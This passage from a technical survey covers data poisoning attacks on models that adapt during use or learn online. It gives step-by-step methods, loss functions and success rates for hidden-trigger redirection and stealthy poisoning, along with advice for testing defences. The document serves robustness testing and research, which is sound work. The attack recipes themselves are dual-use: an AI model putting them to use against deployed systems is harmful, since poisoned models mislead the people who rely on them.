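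Later work showed that such averages combine very different results for individual targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 images of aeroplanes, with each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes as the false label, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.9%. The attack worked on all eight networks in 59% of the combinations, but on fewer than 40% of the networks in 17% of them. The hardest images to poison were those that networks trained on clean data classified correctly throughout training, with success as low as 47% for some false labels.

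Xu and colleagues also propose a way to rank targets without running an attack. Their method takes one gradient step on the target with the false label and finds the smallest step size that changes the model's answer. For a model that itself takes a single step per batch, this is close to what the attacker needs to know, because it shows how large an update the attacker's inputs would have to produce.

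An attack on an adapting model would match the gradient of the adaptation loss instead of the labelled training loss, and would have to account for the gradient's size as well as its direction. In the unguarded one-parameter model, the inputs 1.1 and 2 both produce gradients that lower $w$, so both have a perfect cosine similarity, but 1.1 lowers $w$ by 0.011 and 2 lowers it by 0.2. Training for many epochs can make up for weak gradients, so the plain dot product is the better objective when the model takes only one step.

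### Choosing a method and catching a failed search

The form of the update and the ownership of the query largely determine where to start:

| Situation | Try first | If the search stalls |
|---|---|---|
| A few smooth steps, no hidden randomness | The exact gradient | More random starts |
| Many smooth steps | The exact step-wise gradient, or a truncated one | A shorter inner loop for crafting, with the full loop for testing |
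| A threshold or selection step | BPDA with a smooth replacement | Random search on both sides of the threshold |
| Hidden random numbers, cheap update | EoT, adding samples until the damage stops growing | A fixed seed, to see how much of the apparent robustness is due to randomness |
| Retraining or an opaque solver, attacker's own inputs scored | Both versions of GMSA | A loss suited to the defence |
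| Retraining or an opaque solver, someone else's query | Gradient matching | More surrogates, of different types |

Before any of these, Croce and colleagues recommend trying attacks that transfer from the fixed model and attacks that use only the model's answers. Both take little compute, and a method designed for the update should beat them. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the fixed model, so when that model is robust, most of the transferred "attacks" are clean images. The tester should also transfer the perturbed images that failed, since the updated model may misclassify them.

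Athalye and colleagues list signs that a search has failed, and most of them apply to update attacks:

- A single step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack without gradients beats one with them.
- Random sampling finds damaging inputs that the gradient search missed. In the guarded example, 40% of random inputs between 0 and 2 lower the prediction, while the gradient search from 2 finds nothing.
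- Damage fails to grow, or even shrinks, when the attacker may change the input more. A search of the guarded model that starts at its upper limit finds a drop of 0.119 when the limit is 1.7 and none when it is 2, although every input allowed in the first case is also allowed in the second.
- The attack falls short of complete success when the attacker may change the input without limit.

The last sign is reliable only when the referee scores the attacker's own inputs, because the attacker could then replace them with images of something else. An attack on another user's query may have a real limit on its effect. In the guarded model, for example, no input lowers the honest prediction by more than 0.144.

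Different attacks may succeed on different images, so the tester should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. The final score should come from a new run of the full update, using random numbers that were not used to craft the attacks.

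## Testing image classifiers that adapt to each batch

Image classifiers that adapt to each batch are the best-studied adapting models, but published attacks on them rest on very different assumptions. In some, the attacker has the model's current parameters and everyone's images, while in others the attacker has neither. The attacks also differ in whether the attacker's images share a batch with the images they target. This difference explains much of the disagreement between their results.

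### Full knowledge: the Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues give the attacker almost everything. In their Distribution Invading Attack, from 2023, the attacker knows the parameters the model holds just before the update, can read every other image in the batch, and adds a few images to it. The search for those images repeats four steps, 500 times in the experiments:

1. Put the attacker's current images into the batch with the honest ones.
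2. Recompute the mean and variance in every normalisation layer from that batch and, optionally, take the model's gradient step.
3. Measure the attacker's loss on the honest images, using the updated model.
4. Move each pixel of the attacker's images by 1/255 in the direction that lowers this loss, and clip it to the valid range.

This is projected gradient descent with the update inside the loop. Changing the loss changes the attacker's goal. A targeted attack uses the cross-entropy between the model's answer on one chosen image and a false label. An indiscriminate attack uses the negative of the ordinary loss on all honest images, so that lowering it raises their error. A stealthy targeted attack tries to redirect the chosen image while keeping the rest correct:

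$$L(\text{chosen image, false label}) + \omega\,L(\text{other honest images, true labels}).$$

When the attacker controlled 40 of the 200 images in a CIFAR-10-C batch and $\omega$ was 0.1, the stealthy version still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other honest images by only about two points. Without the second term, the success rate was 92.8%. The stealthy and indiscriminate versions also require the attacker to know the honest images' true labels.

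Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 images with medium-severity corruption. One method only re-estimates the batch statistics. The others are Tent and four kinds of *pseudo-labelling*, in which the model trains on its own predictions as if they were correct. Each batch was one trial, with a random target image and a random false label. There were 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C. The attacker's images could have any valid pixel values. The table lists the methods from least to most vulnerable, with the percentage of trials in which the target image received the false label.

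| Benchmark | 5 attacker images | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 23.2–25.9 | 45.7–55.5 | 82.9–92.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 26.1–46.8 | 71.6–93.7 | 99.9–100 |
| ImageNet-C | 57.9–80.8 | 92.8–99.5 | 100 | – |

In the indiscriminate attack on ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error on untouched images from 47.8% to 79.0% when only the batch statistics adapted, and from 45.5% to 75.0% under Tent. When only the statistics adapted, five malicious images added about 9 percentage points and ten added about 19, so the increase was at first almost in proportion to the number of malicious images.

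When the attacker's pixel changes were limited to 8/255, which makes them almost invisible, near-certain success on ImageNet-C took 32 images instead of about 16. Wu and colleagues also disguised the attack as weather by optimising the intensity and direction of artificial snowflakes. Twenty such images redirected the target in 60% to 68% of trials. Each type of corruption had only 25 trials, so a single trial moves the result by four percentage points.

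Average success rates can hide large differences between conditions. When only the statistics adapted, five malicious images redirected the target in every trial with defocus blur but in only 48% of trials with altered brightness. Which network is more vulnerable can also depend on the number of malicious images, so testing with only one number could rank two networks incorrectly. With ten images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against VGG-19 and 16% against a wide ResNet. With forty, the rates were 79% and 94%.

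### Which part of the update does the damage

Most of these experiments left out the optional gradient step, so the attacker's gradient came entirely from the shared batch statistics. For one channel of one layer, let $h_i$ be the activation of the attacker's image, $h_t$ that of the target, and $z_i$ and $z_t$ the same activations after normalisation. In a batch of $n$ images with standard deviation $\sigma$,

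$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_i} = -\frac{1}{n\sigma}\,(1 + z_t z_i).$$

The 1 in the bracket comes from the shift in the batch mean, and the product comes from the change in its spread. (The appendix by Wu and colleagues prints a minus sign in the bracket, which fails a finite-difference check. In a batch with activations 1, 2, 3 and 2, raising the 1 slightly raises the normalised value of the 3 at a rate of 0.35. With the minus sign, the formula gives −1.06.)

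Because of the factor $1/n$, a small change to one image among 200 has little influence, but an attacker who may use any valid pixels can make large changes. Suppose the honest activations in a channel have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten of the 200 images each produce the value 10. The batch mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 2.39. Normalisation then turns an honest activation of 0.4 into −0.04 and reduces the spread of the honest activations to 42% of what it was.

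Adding the gradient step to the simulation took about ten times as much computation and changed little. The success rate rose in some settings and fell in others, by less than a percentage point in most and by at most 2.5, which chance could produce in 375 or 750 trials. In the main experiments, no method was more vulnerable than re-estimating statistics alone. The gradient step slightly protected the target, probably because it moved the model away from the one the attacker had optimised against.

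That result holds for one small step, but the attack succeeded less often when the model took larger or repeated steps. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack on Tent succeeded 75.7% of the time at the usual learning rate of 0.001, 52.0% at 0.005, and 58.1% with five steps at the usual rate. The attacker in these runs did not simulate the gradient step, so the lower figures may partly reflect a weaker attack. A tester whose model takes large or repeated steps should include them in the simulation.

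In these experiments, the model adapted before it classified each batch, so the gradient step could affect predictions for that batch. By default, Tent predicts before taking the gradient step, so an attack could affect the current batch only through the shared statistics. Wu and colleagues also scored each attack on the batch that contained it, so their success rates show how vulnerable the statistics are but give little evidence of lasting damage to the parameters.

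This route requires batch normalisation. If a network normalises every image separately, an attacker's images cannot affect a benign image's activations until the parameters change, so the attacker must simulate the gradient step. The networks in Wu and colleagues' architecture comparison all use batch normalisation, so the high success rates cannot be used to predict how vulnerable a classifier with layer or group normalisation would be. If such a classifier makes its predictions before it updates, images in the same batch cannot affect one another, and a test has to look for damage in later batches.

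### Poisoned images from a separately trained surrogate

Also in 2023, Cong and colleagues studied an attacker who sees neither the service's parameters nor its outputs. The attacker knows roughly what data the developers trained on and uses similar data to train a surrogate model. The surrogate may have a different architecture from the target; in one case, the surrogate is a VGG-11 and the target is a ResNet-18. The attack, TePA, searches for images that make the surrogate's predictions as uncertain as possible. It randomly resizes the images during the search so that they don't fit the surrogate too closely.

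Their experiments cover four adaptation methods, two of which handle one image at a time. One of these, Test-Time Training, lost 34 points of accuracy to ten poisoned images. It lost 6 points when poisoned images made up a tenth of the stream. In both cases, no clean image shared a batch with a poisoned one, so the damage must have come through updates the model kept from earlier images. Wu and colleagues excluded single-image methods because those methods predict each image independently, but this is true only of methods that reset after each image.

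The other is Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA), which keeps running normalisation statistics and updates them with each image:

$$\hat\mu_t = (1 - m_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + m_t\,\mu_t, \qquad m_t = 0.1\,w^t + \xi.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean computed from several altered copies of the current image. The weight $m_t$ starts near 0.1 and shrinks towards the small constant $\xi$, so early images count for more. With $w = 0.9$ and $\xi = 0.005$, if the first ten images are poisoned, they make up 48% of the running mean once the model has processed them, and about 27% after fifty clean images have followed. If the same ten arrive after a hundred clean images, they make up only 5%.

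TePA sends all its poisoned images before the service handles anyone else's, when this kind of update rule is most vulnerable. Su and colleagues object that a real attacker seldom controls the start of the stream. A test should therefore repeat the attack at several points in the stream.

### Distilling the model as it changes

Su and colleagues designed their benchmark, Realistic Test-Time Data Poisoning (RTTDP), to remove such advantages. The attacker has the model as originally released, but not its current parameters or other people's images. The attacker inserts poisoned images into a running stream, at regular intervals or in a burst.

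As the service adapts, the attacker's copy of the original model becomes outdated. The attacker keeps it current by *surrogate distillation*, which means training the copy to reproduce the service's answers. After each poisoned batch $A$, the attacker compares the class probabilities $p(x)$ from the service with the surrogate's probabilities $\hat p(x)$ and takes ten gradient steps to reduce

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big].$$

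The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The comparison uses only answers to images the attacker has already sent, so it needs no extra queries. It requires the full probabilities, and a service that returned only the most likely label would reveal much less.

Distillation gave the attacker most of the benefit of seeing the real parameters. One of the CIFAR-10-C targets was EATA, a successor to Tent that skips uncertain images and favours varied predictions. The attack on EATA produced an error of 23.3% on honest images when crafted on the outdated original model, 45.2% when crafted on the distilled surrogate and 52.3% when crafted on the service's actual parameters.

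The attacker also has no images from honest users on which to measure damage. Su and colleagues therefore score the attack on the poisoned images themselves and add a penalty that keeps their internal features close to those of the clean originals. At each layer, the penalty compares the mean and covariance of an image's activations before and after poisoning. The attacker could instead fill half of each simulated batch with their own clean images and optimise the other half to harm them, but the search would then exploit the statistics of that particular mixture, and harmless images would take up half of the attacker's allowance.

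The attacker wants the model to learn wrong answers on images whose features inside the network look ordinary, so that the errors spread to benign images with similar features. The search does not simulate this learning because, like most of Wu and colleagues' runs, it recomputes the batch statistics but omits the gradient step.

Two losses define the target prediction for a poisoned image. The high-entropy loss removes all probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others. The low-entropy loss makes the model confident in one wrong class, with a different wrong class for each true class. It is meant for methods that ignore uncertain images or give less weight to classes the model predicts too often.

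Su and colleagues explain the high-entropy attack by saying that uncertain images produce large updates, which is only partly right for Tent. With two classes and a difference $s$ between their scores, the slope of the entropy with respect to $s$ is $-s\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The slope is zero when the classes are equally likely and steepest when their probabilities are near 82% and 18%. The attack may work because its images are not quite evenly split between classes, or because small differences in probability grow as the model minimises entropy.

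The table gives the percentage of unpoisoned CIFAR-10-C images that each method misclassified when the poison arrived at regular intervals. Su and colleagues adapted the two earlier attacks to the new rules. SAR is a variant of Tent designed for noisy streams, CoTTA averages its weights over time, and ROID keeps blending the original model back in.

| Method | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, adapted | TePA, adapted | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
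|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adapting models are more robust than earlier attacks had suggested. The figures support this for CoTTA and ROID, and for the earlier attacks without their special access, but not for Tent, whose error almost quadrupled under the high-entropy attack.

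A model that never adapts provides a baseline for judging whether adaptation is still worthwhile under attack. On CIFAR-10-C, this frozen model misclassified 43.8% of the images. The worst attacks pushed Tent and EATA above that error rate, while CoTTA, ROID and SAR stayed far below it. On ImageNet-C, the frozen model's error was 82.1%, and none of the four adapting methods tested exceeded 78.0% under any of the attacks, so adapting still helped.

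The benchmark restricts what the attacker knows much more than what the attacker can send. Half of the stream was poisoned, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of its full range, or about 77 levels out of 255. Both choices favour the attacker, which makes the resilience of CoTTA and ROID more impressive. For the same reason, Tent's error of 73.9% does not show how it would perform if the attacker supplied only one image in twenty.

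Su and colleagues also tried the two versions of the Greedy Model Space Attack on other people's images, though neither was designed for this. The averaging version raised Tent's error to 38.8%, about twice the normal figure but well below what the high-entropy attack achieved.

### Redirecting only the images that carry a trigger

Nguyen and Nguyen put the attacker's images back in the same batch as the victims'. Their attacker has the released model and a collection of images, and wants the model to give one false label to any image with a chosen trigger while its other predictions look normal. The two main triggers were patches in the corners of the image and a faint wave pattern across all of it.

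Since the attacker cannot see the service's batches, the attack rehearses on made-up ones. In each of 500 rounds, it divides the attacker's own images at random into three groups:

- Between 5% and 20% play the victims and carry the trigger.
- Between 40% and 60% play the attacker's contribution and carry the perturbations under development.
- The rest play other users' images and stay unaltered.

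The original model processes all three groups as one batch. The attack loss measures how far the predictions for the pretend victims are from the false label. The stealth loss measures how much adding triggers and perturbations changes the predictions on the unaltered images. Every image takes a turn in the attacker's group, so each eventually gets a perturbation that has to work in many different batches.

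Nguyen and Nguyen call this meta-learning, but their algorithm never simulates a gradient step. It computes both losses with the original parameters $\theta_0$, and the perturbations affect the pretend victims only through the shared batch statistics. Like MAML, the method learns one set of values across many random tasks, but it has no inner step on the parameters and so needs no mixed second derivative. In practice it is closer to expectation over transformation, with random batches in place of random image changes.

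The attack gradient $a$ and the stealth gradient $c$ nearly always conflicted, with a negative cosine between them in 99.9% of rounds. On CIFAR-10-C, optimising the attack loss alone redirected 87.4% of triggered images, and simply adding the stealth loss reduced this to 37.7%.

Nguyen and Nguyen give priority to the attack. Their update direction $d$ has to stay close to $a$, with distance measured so that movement towards $c$ costs more as the two gradients diverge:

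$$\|d - a\|_M \le 0.5\,\|a\|, \qquad M = I + \lambda u u^\top, \qquad \lambda = \kappa(1 - \cos(a, c)).$$

The unit vector $u$ points from the direction of $a$ towards that of $c$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Within this region, the method picks the direction with the best worst-case improvement over all mixtures of the two losses. If the gradients are equal in size and exactly opposed, their sum is zero, so a search that adds them stops. With ordinary distance, the method would keep half of the attack gradient. With $\kappa = 10$, the setting used for CIFAR, $\lambda$ is 20 and the method keeps 89%. On CIFAR-10-C this raised the success rate to 91.0%.

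Across three benchmarks, five adaptation methods and the two triggers, the success rate ranged from 67% to 97% and averaged 88%. The attacker supplied half of every batch and could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. The average success rate was about 60% when the attacker's share of the batch varied at random between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was usually near 10%. Replacing the ResNet-32 with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C lowered the success rate to between 37% and 76%.

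The evidence for stealth is less consistent. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed much closer to normal than under FCA, a 2025 attack by Rifat and colleagues that the paper uses for comparison. Two other measures showed little or no improvement over optimising the attack loss alone. The shift in prediction uncertainty was 0.225 against 0.245, and the change in how often predictions differed between an image and an altered copy was 20.2 against 20.1. An operator who watches only label frequencies might therefore miss the attack, but could notice it by also checking altered copies.

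### Adaptation shared between devices

In federated learning, many devices improve a common model without sharing their data. Each trains on its own inputs and sends the change in its parameters to a server, which averages the changes and sends out a new model. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the devices adapt to unlabelled images while in use. An attacker who controls one device can then affect people whose images are never processed in the same batch as the attacker's, or even on the same computer.

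The attacker sees only the global model that the server sends out, $\theta^t$ in round $t$, and has to guess what the others will contribute. The estimate starts from the average change in the global model over recent rounds and subtracts the attacker's own past share. Adding the attacker's planned change gives a prediction of the next global model:

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\,\big(\widehat{\Delta\theta}_{\text{others}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{attacker}}\big).$$

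When the real model arrives, the attacker corrects the estimate by distillation, comparing the two models' predictions on a small set of clean images. The attacker then finds poisoned images with a search like that of Su and colleagues, using a similar penalty for unusual features. Another loss pushes the statistics of the early normalisation layers in a chosen direction, so that the shift persists in the averaged model.

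The server's averaging weakens the attack. If ten devices with equal amounts of data take part, each supplies a tenth of the combined change. The attacker must also keep the size of its own change within normal bounds, and the server might not select the attacker's device in every round. Iftee and colleagues still report substantial and lasting damage across many honest devices.

### Why the results disagree

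| Attack | What the attacker knows | Attacker's share of the inputs | Do poisoned and honest images share a batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution Invading Attack | Current parameters and every image | 2.5–20% in the main targeted tests | Yes |
| TePA | Similar training data | Ten images, or 10% of the stream | Not for the single-image methods |
| RTTDP | Original model and answers to own images | 50% | Apparently not |
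| Nguyen and Nguyen | Original model | 50% in the main tests | Yes |
| FedPoisonTTP | Each new global model | One device's data | No |

The entry for RTTDP needs a qualification because Su and colleagues define a batch as a mixture of poisoned and honest images, but describe the poison in their experiments as arriving between honest batches. An honest batch's own statistics are then clean, so only changes in the stored parameters can harm it.

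This would explain why the two main studies disagree about Tent. Wu and colleagues found it slightly less vulnerable than re-estimating the statistics alone, because their attack worked through the shared statistics and the gradient step interfered with it. Su and colleagues found it the most vulnerable of seven methods on CIFAR-10-C, because in their runs the gradient step carried the damage into later batches.

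The Distribution Invading Attack appears much weaker when adapted, for several reasons. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images among 200 raised Tent's error by about 30 points in the original study. In the adapted version, the attacker supplied half of the stream but raised the error by less than 4 points. That attacker also had to limit pixel changes, had an outdated model and could not see the honest images, and the image corruption was more severe. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the attacker knowing less.

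An attack can also look weak because it was designed for a different goal. Nguyen and Nguyen ran Su and colleagues' attack on Tent and measured how many triggered CIFAR-10-C images received the chosen label. With the attack, 7.6% did, compared with 2.9% without it. When they optimised the same loss over their random batches, the figure rose to 25.4%, compared with 89.6% for their own attack.

A tester can separate damage caused by the batch statistics from damage caused by the gradient step by running the same poisoned images with the step off and then on. With the step off, any damage to clean images in the same batch comes from the statistics. Turning it on shows whether the step adds to that damage or reduces it, provided the model makes its predictions after the update. To measure lasting harm, the tester sends a poisoned batch followed by clean batches and scores only the clean ones.

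Each run needs a control in which the attacker's images are present but unaltered. Leaving them out would change the size and make-up of the batch, which affects the error even without an attack. The frozen model should also classify the same benign images, since an attacked model may still make fewer errors than one that never adapts.

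## Planning a long sequence of inputs against a learner that keeps its updates

In most of the batch attacks above, the attacker chooses each poisoned batch for its own effect, even when the damage persists in the model. If a learner keeps its updates, every input also changes the model that processes later inputs, so an attacker can use one input to prepare for another. The input that does the most immediate damage may therefore be a poor one to start with.

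The one-parameter model, again starting at $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1, shows this in two steps. The attacker may send any inputs between 0 and 4, and the model then answers the honest query.

| Inputs sent | Weight afterwards | Loss on the honest query |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.025 | 0.0003 |
| 4, then 4 | 0.52 | 0.115 |
| 4, then 0 | −0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.5, then 4 | −0.215 | 0.738 |
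| 0.5 twenty times, then 4 | −0.438 | 1.03 |

An attacker who always picks the most damaging next input sends 4 first. No second input in the range then increases the loss, and another 4 undoes most of the harm. The best pair starts with 0.5, which does almost no damage on its own. An input of 4 multiplies the weight by −0.6 and adds 0.4, so the higher the weight is before that input, the lower it ends up. Twenty inputs of 0.5 raise the weight to 1.40 while the honest loss stays below 0.08, and a final 4 then does over 40% more damage than it would have done at the start.

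*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack that follows this pattern. A quiet *accumulative phase* makes the model more sensitive to one *trigger batch*, and a single update on that batch then wrecks the model's performance before anyone monitoring it can step in. According to *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), the attacker optimises the inputs in the accumulative phase and the trigger batch together.

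### Poisoning as a control problem

Engineers who steer a vehicle or a chemical plant face a similar problem, since each action changes the conditions for the next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, used their mathematics to describe an attacker who sits between a data source and a learner and may alter each item as it passes. The problem becomes a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action taken and chance:

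- The **state** is the learner's current parameters $\theta_t$ together with the clean item $z_t$ that has just arrived.
- The **action** is the altered item $a_t$ that the attacker passes on. The learner then updates to $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$.
- The **cost** of a step is $g = \lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$. The first term measures how far the learner is from what the attacker wants, and the second how much the attacker changed the item.
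- **Chance** enters through the next clean item, which comes from a distribution $P$ that the attacker doesn't know.

The attacker looks for a *policy* $\phi$, a rule that turns states into actions, with the lowest expected total cost

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,g\big(s_t, \phi(s_t)\big),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The attacker doesn't know $P$, so it uses the items seen so far in its place. The first of the paper's two attackers uses *model predictive control*. At every step it samples a possible future from those past items, uses a standard solver to find the best sequence of the next $h$ actions, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next real item arrives. This requires the formula of the update rule. The second attacker uses a reinforcement learning method called DDPG, in which one network proposes actions,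 another learns to predict their long-run cost, and the first improves by following the second's gradient. This attacker doesn't need the formula if it can practise on a working copy of the learner.

Zhang and colleagues tried both on a learner that sorts a stream of numbers into two clusters. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. A *clairvoyant* attacker, who knows the entire future stream, shows the best possible result.

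| Attacker | Total cost over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimising each step's cost | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control, $h = 100$ | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

Both planners came within 1% of the clairvoyant cost, while the greedy attacker achieved only 11% of the possible reduction. The planners altered the early items heavily to move the centres to the target, then needed only small changes to keep them there. Ten further streams, drawn from real datasets, gave similar results. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven streams where the computing budget allowed $h = 80$. On the other three, $h$ was only 20 and reinforcement learning did better. In several of the tasks, the planners' cumulative cost was higher than with no attack for about the first fifty steps, so they would have ranked last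 in a test that stopped there.

A simpler learner shows why greedy planning fails. Suppose it keeps one number $\theta$, starting at 0, and moves a tenth of the way towards each input. Honest inputs are all 0, and the attacker wants $\theta$ to be 1. The attacker's loss at each step is $a^2 + (\theta' - 1)^2$, where $a$ is its input and $\theta'$ is the number after the update. A greedy attacker minimises each step's loss separately, so it counts the full penalty for a large $a$ but only one step of the lasting benefit from moving $\theta$. It settles at $a = 0.09$, with a loss of 0.83 per step, only slightly less than the loss of 1 from doing nothing. Sending 0.5 every time gives a loss of 1.15 at the first step, but the loss then falls towards 0.5 per step.

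(In the logistic-regression tasks, the printed cost scores the model before the update. A strictly greedy attacker could not affect that term and would leave the data alone, which makes it a weak baseline there.)

Zhang and colleagues also bounded what ignorance of $P$ can cost. If the attacker's estimate differs from $P$ by $\varepsilon$ in total absolute difference, and no single step costs more than $C_{\max}$, the attacker's total cost exceeds the optimum by at most

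$$\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At the paper's discount of 0.99, the bound is $9{,}900\,C_{\max}\varepsilon$. The total cannot exceed $100\,C_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. The experiments give much better evidence than the theorem does that a rough estimate suffices. But they assume that the attacker sees the learner's exact parameters at every step, and they used small learners with inputs of at most 30 dimensions.

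### Scoring the last model or every model

The best plan also depends on when the attacker wants the damage to occur. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two goals. A *semi-online* attacker maximises $f(w_T)$, which depends only on the model at the end of the stream. This fits a developer who trains on a stream and then deploys the result. A *fully online* attacker maximises the sum $\sum_t f(w_t)$, which fits a model that people use while it adapts.

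A clairvoyant attacker knows the stream, its order and the update rule, and may alter up to $K$ examples within fixed limits. It computes the gradient for each example with the same backward recursion as step-wise differentiation, but must still choose which positions to alter. The *incremental* attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the largest gradient. The *interval* attack tries every run of $K$ consecutive examples. *Teach-and-reinforce* alters a block at the start, then evenly spaced examples after it.

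Wang and Chaudhuri tested these attacks on logistic regression, using streams of 400 examples and three learning-rate schedules. Incremental and interval attacks worked best for the semi-online goal, and teach-and-reinforce worked best for the fully online one. The best order-aware attack did better than two simpler attacks. One of these crafted its points as if the learner trained on the whole set at once and inserted them at random positions, and the other only flipped labels. On a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, though, the order-aware attacks were not very effective either.

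For the semi-online goal, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and on the start when it fell fast. The one-number learner helps explain why. If it receives 400 inputs at the paper's learning rates for handwritten digits, the last input has about seven times as much influence on the final number as the first when the rate is constant at 0.005, and about twice as much when the rate is $0.1/\sqrt{t}$. When the rate is $0.25/t$, the first input has nearly a hundred times as much influence as the last.

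The fast schedule was also the most vulnerable of the three, and the semi-online goal seemed easier to achieve than the fully online one. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that in both cases a few examples largely determine the model. Testers therefore have reason to place poisoned inputs at several points in the stream and to score the model throughout, since an attack tuned to the final model may look harmless halfway through.

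### Is there a threshold?

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out how much effort an attacker needs. They used a *teacher–student* set-up, a standard tool for studying learning mathematically. A fixed teacher model labels random inputs, and a student of the same form learns from them by gradient descent, using each batch once. The attacker has a target model in mind and blends its labels with the teacher's:

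$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y_{\text{teacher}} + a\,y_{\text{target}}.$$

The attacker tries to minimise both the student's distance from the target and the size of $a$. A constant $C$ sets the weight on the size of $a$, and attack strength is $1/C$.

For a linear student and very large batches, the best long-run attack holds the student at a fraction

$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

of the way from the teacher to the target. This changes smoothly with $C$, but accuracy doesn't. Suppose the target is the teacher with every label reversed. The student's weights are then $1 - 2d$ times the teacher's. At $C = 1.1$ that factor is 0.048, so the outputs are tiny but all have the right sign, and accuracy is still 100%. At $C = 0.9$ the factor is −0.053 and every answer is wrong. The threshold is therefore an attack strength of 1. (The paper's printed formula for accuracy has the two sides of the threshold the wrong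 way round.) Someone who watches only accuracy gets no warning as the attack approaches that point, although the shrinking outputs would give it away.

Smaller batches make the student more vulnerable. If the attacker uses one value of $a$ for a whole batch of $P$ examples and chooses it greedily, the average resting point becomes

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}.$$

At $C = 1$ this gives 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. When examples arrive singly, the average student passes the halfway mark at a strength of one third. Individual runs fluctuate more with small batches, so accuracy falls gradually instead of suddenly. Batch size matters because the attacker must use one $a$ for the whole batch. An attacker who sets each label separately does as well with large batches as with single examples. If the attacker reaches only a fraction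 $\rho$ of each large batch, the penalty for acting rises by a factor of $1/\rho$, so with a tenth of the data the threshold is ten times higher.

The learning rate, at least while it is small, barely affects where the student ends up, but it determines how long the student takes to get there. This doesn't contradict Wang and Chaudhuri, because their vulnerable schedule fell over time, whereas here the rate is constant and the attack never stops.

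Planning one step ahead can be enough if the attacker knows how long the effects of an input last. Greedy attacks did far better in the experiments of Margiotta and colleagues than in those of Zhang and colleagues, and only slightly worse than the clairvoyant attacker. This is probably because Margiotta and colleagues multiply the next step's damage by a factor tuned on past data. For the linear student, that factor is about the number of steps it takes to forget, or 50 in their experiments. The one-number learner forgets over about ten steps. If its greedy attacker multiplies the next step's damage by ten, the attacker starts with an input of 0.91 and settles at exactly 0.5, the best long-run value.

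Margiotta and colleagues saw the same fall in accuracy on real images, both in small networks that updated every layer and in larger pre-trained networks that updated only their last layer. Their attacker controls labels, but most test-time adaptation uses no labels, so the threshold's value of 1 doesn't carry over to it.

### Adversarial Cheap Talk

All these attackers either watch the learner's parameters or know the stream in advance. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies a far more limited attacker. Its target is a reinforcement learner, an agent that observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and changes its behaviour to earn more. The attacker can only append a few extra numbers to each observation, and these numbers have no direct effect on the rewards or on what happens next. It can't hide any part of the real observation, and it sees neither the agent's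 actions nor its parameters. The appended message is a function of the current situation, $m = f_\phi(s)$, and this function stays fixed throughout the agent's training. Real counterparts might be a billboard in view of self-driving cars under training, or tags on items in a recommender system.

The attacker designs the function in advance by *meta-training*. An inner loop trains a new agent from random weights, with the messages attached, and records its average reward over all of training. An outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to lower that reward.

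A metagradient would have to pass through the agent's entire training, with all the risk of exploding that long chains bring. Lu and colleagues avoid it with *evolution strategies*, which need only the final score $F(\phi)$. The method adds random noise to $\phi$, trains an agent for each noisy version, and moves $\phi$ towards the versions that scored well:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

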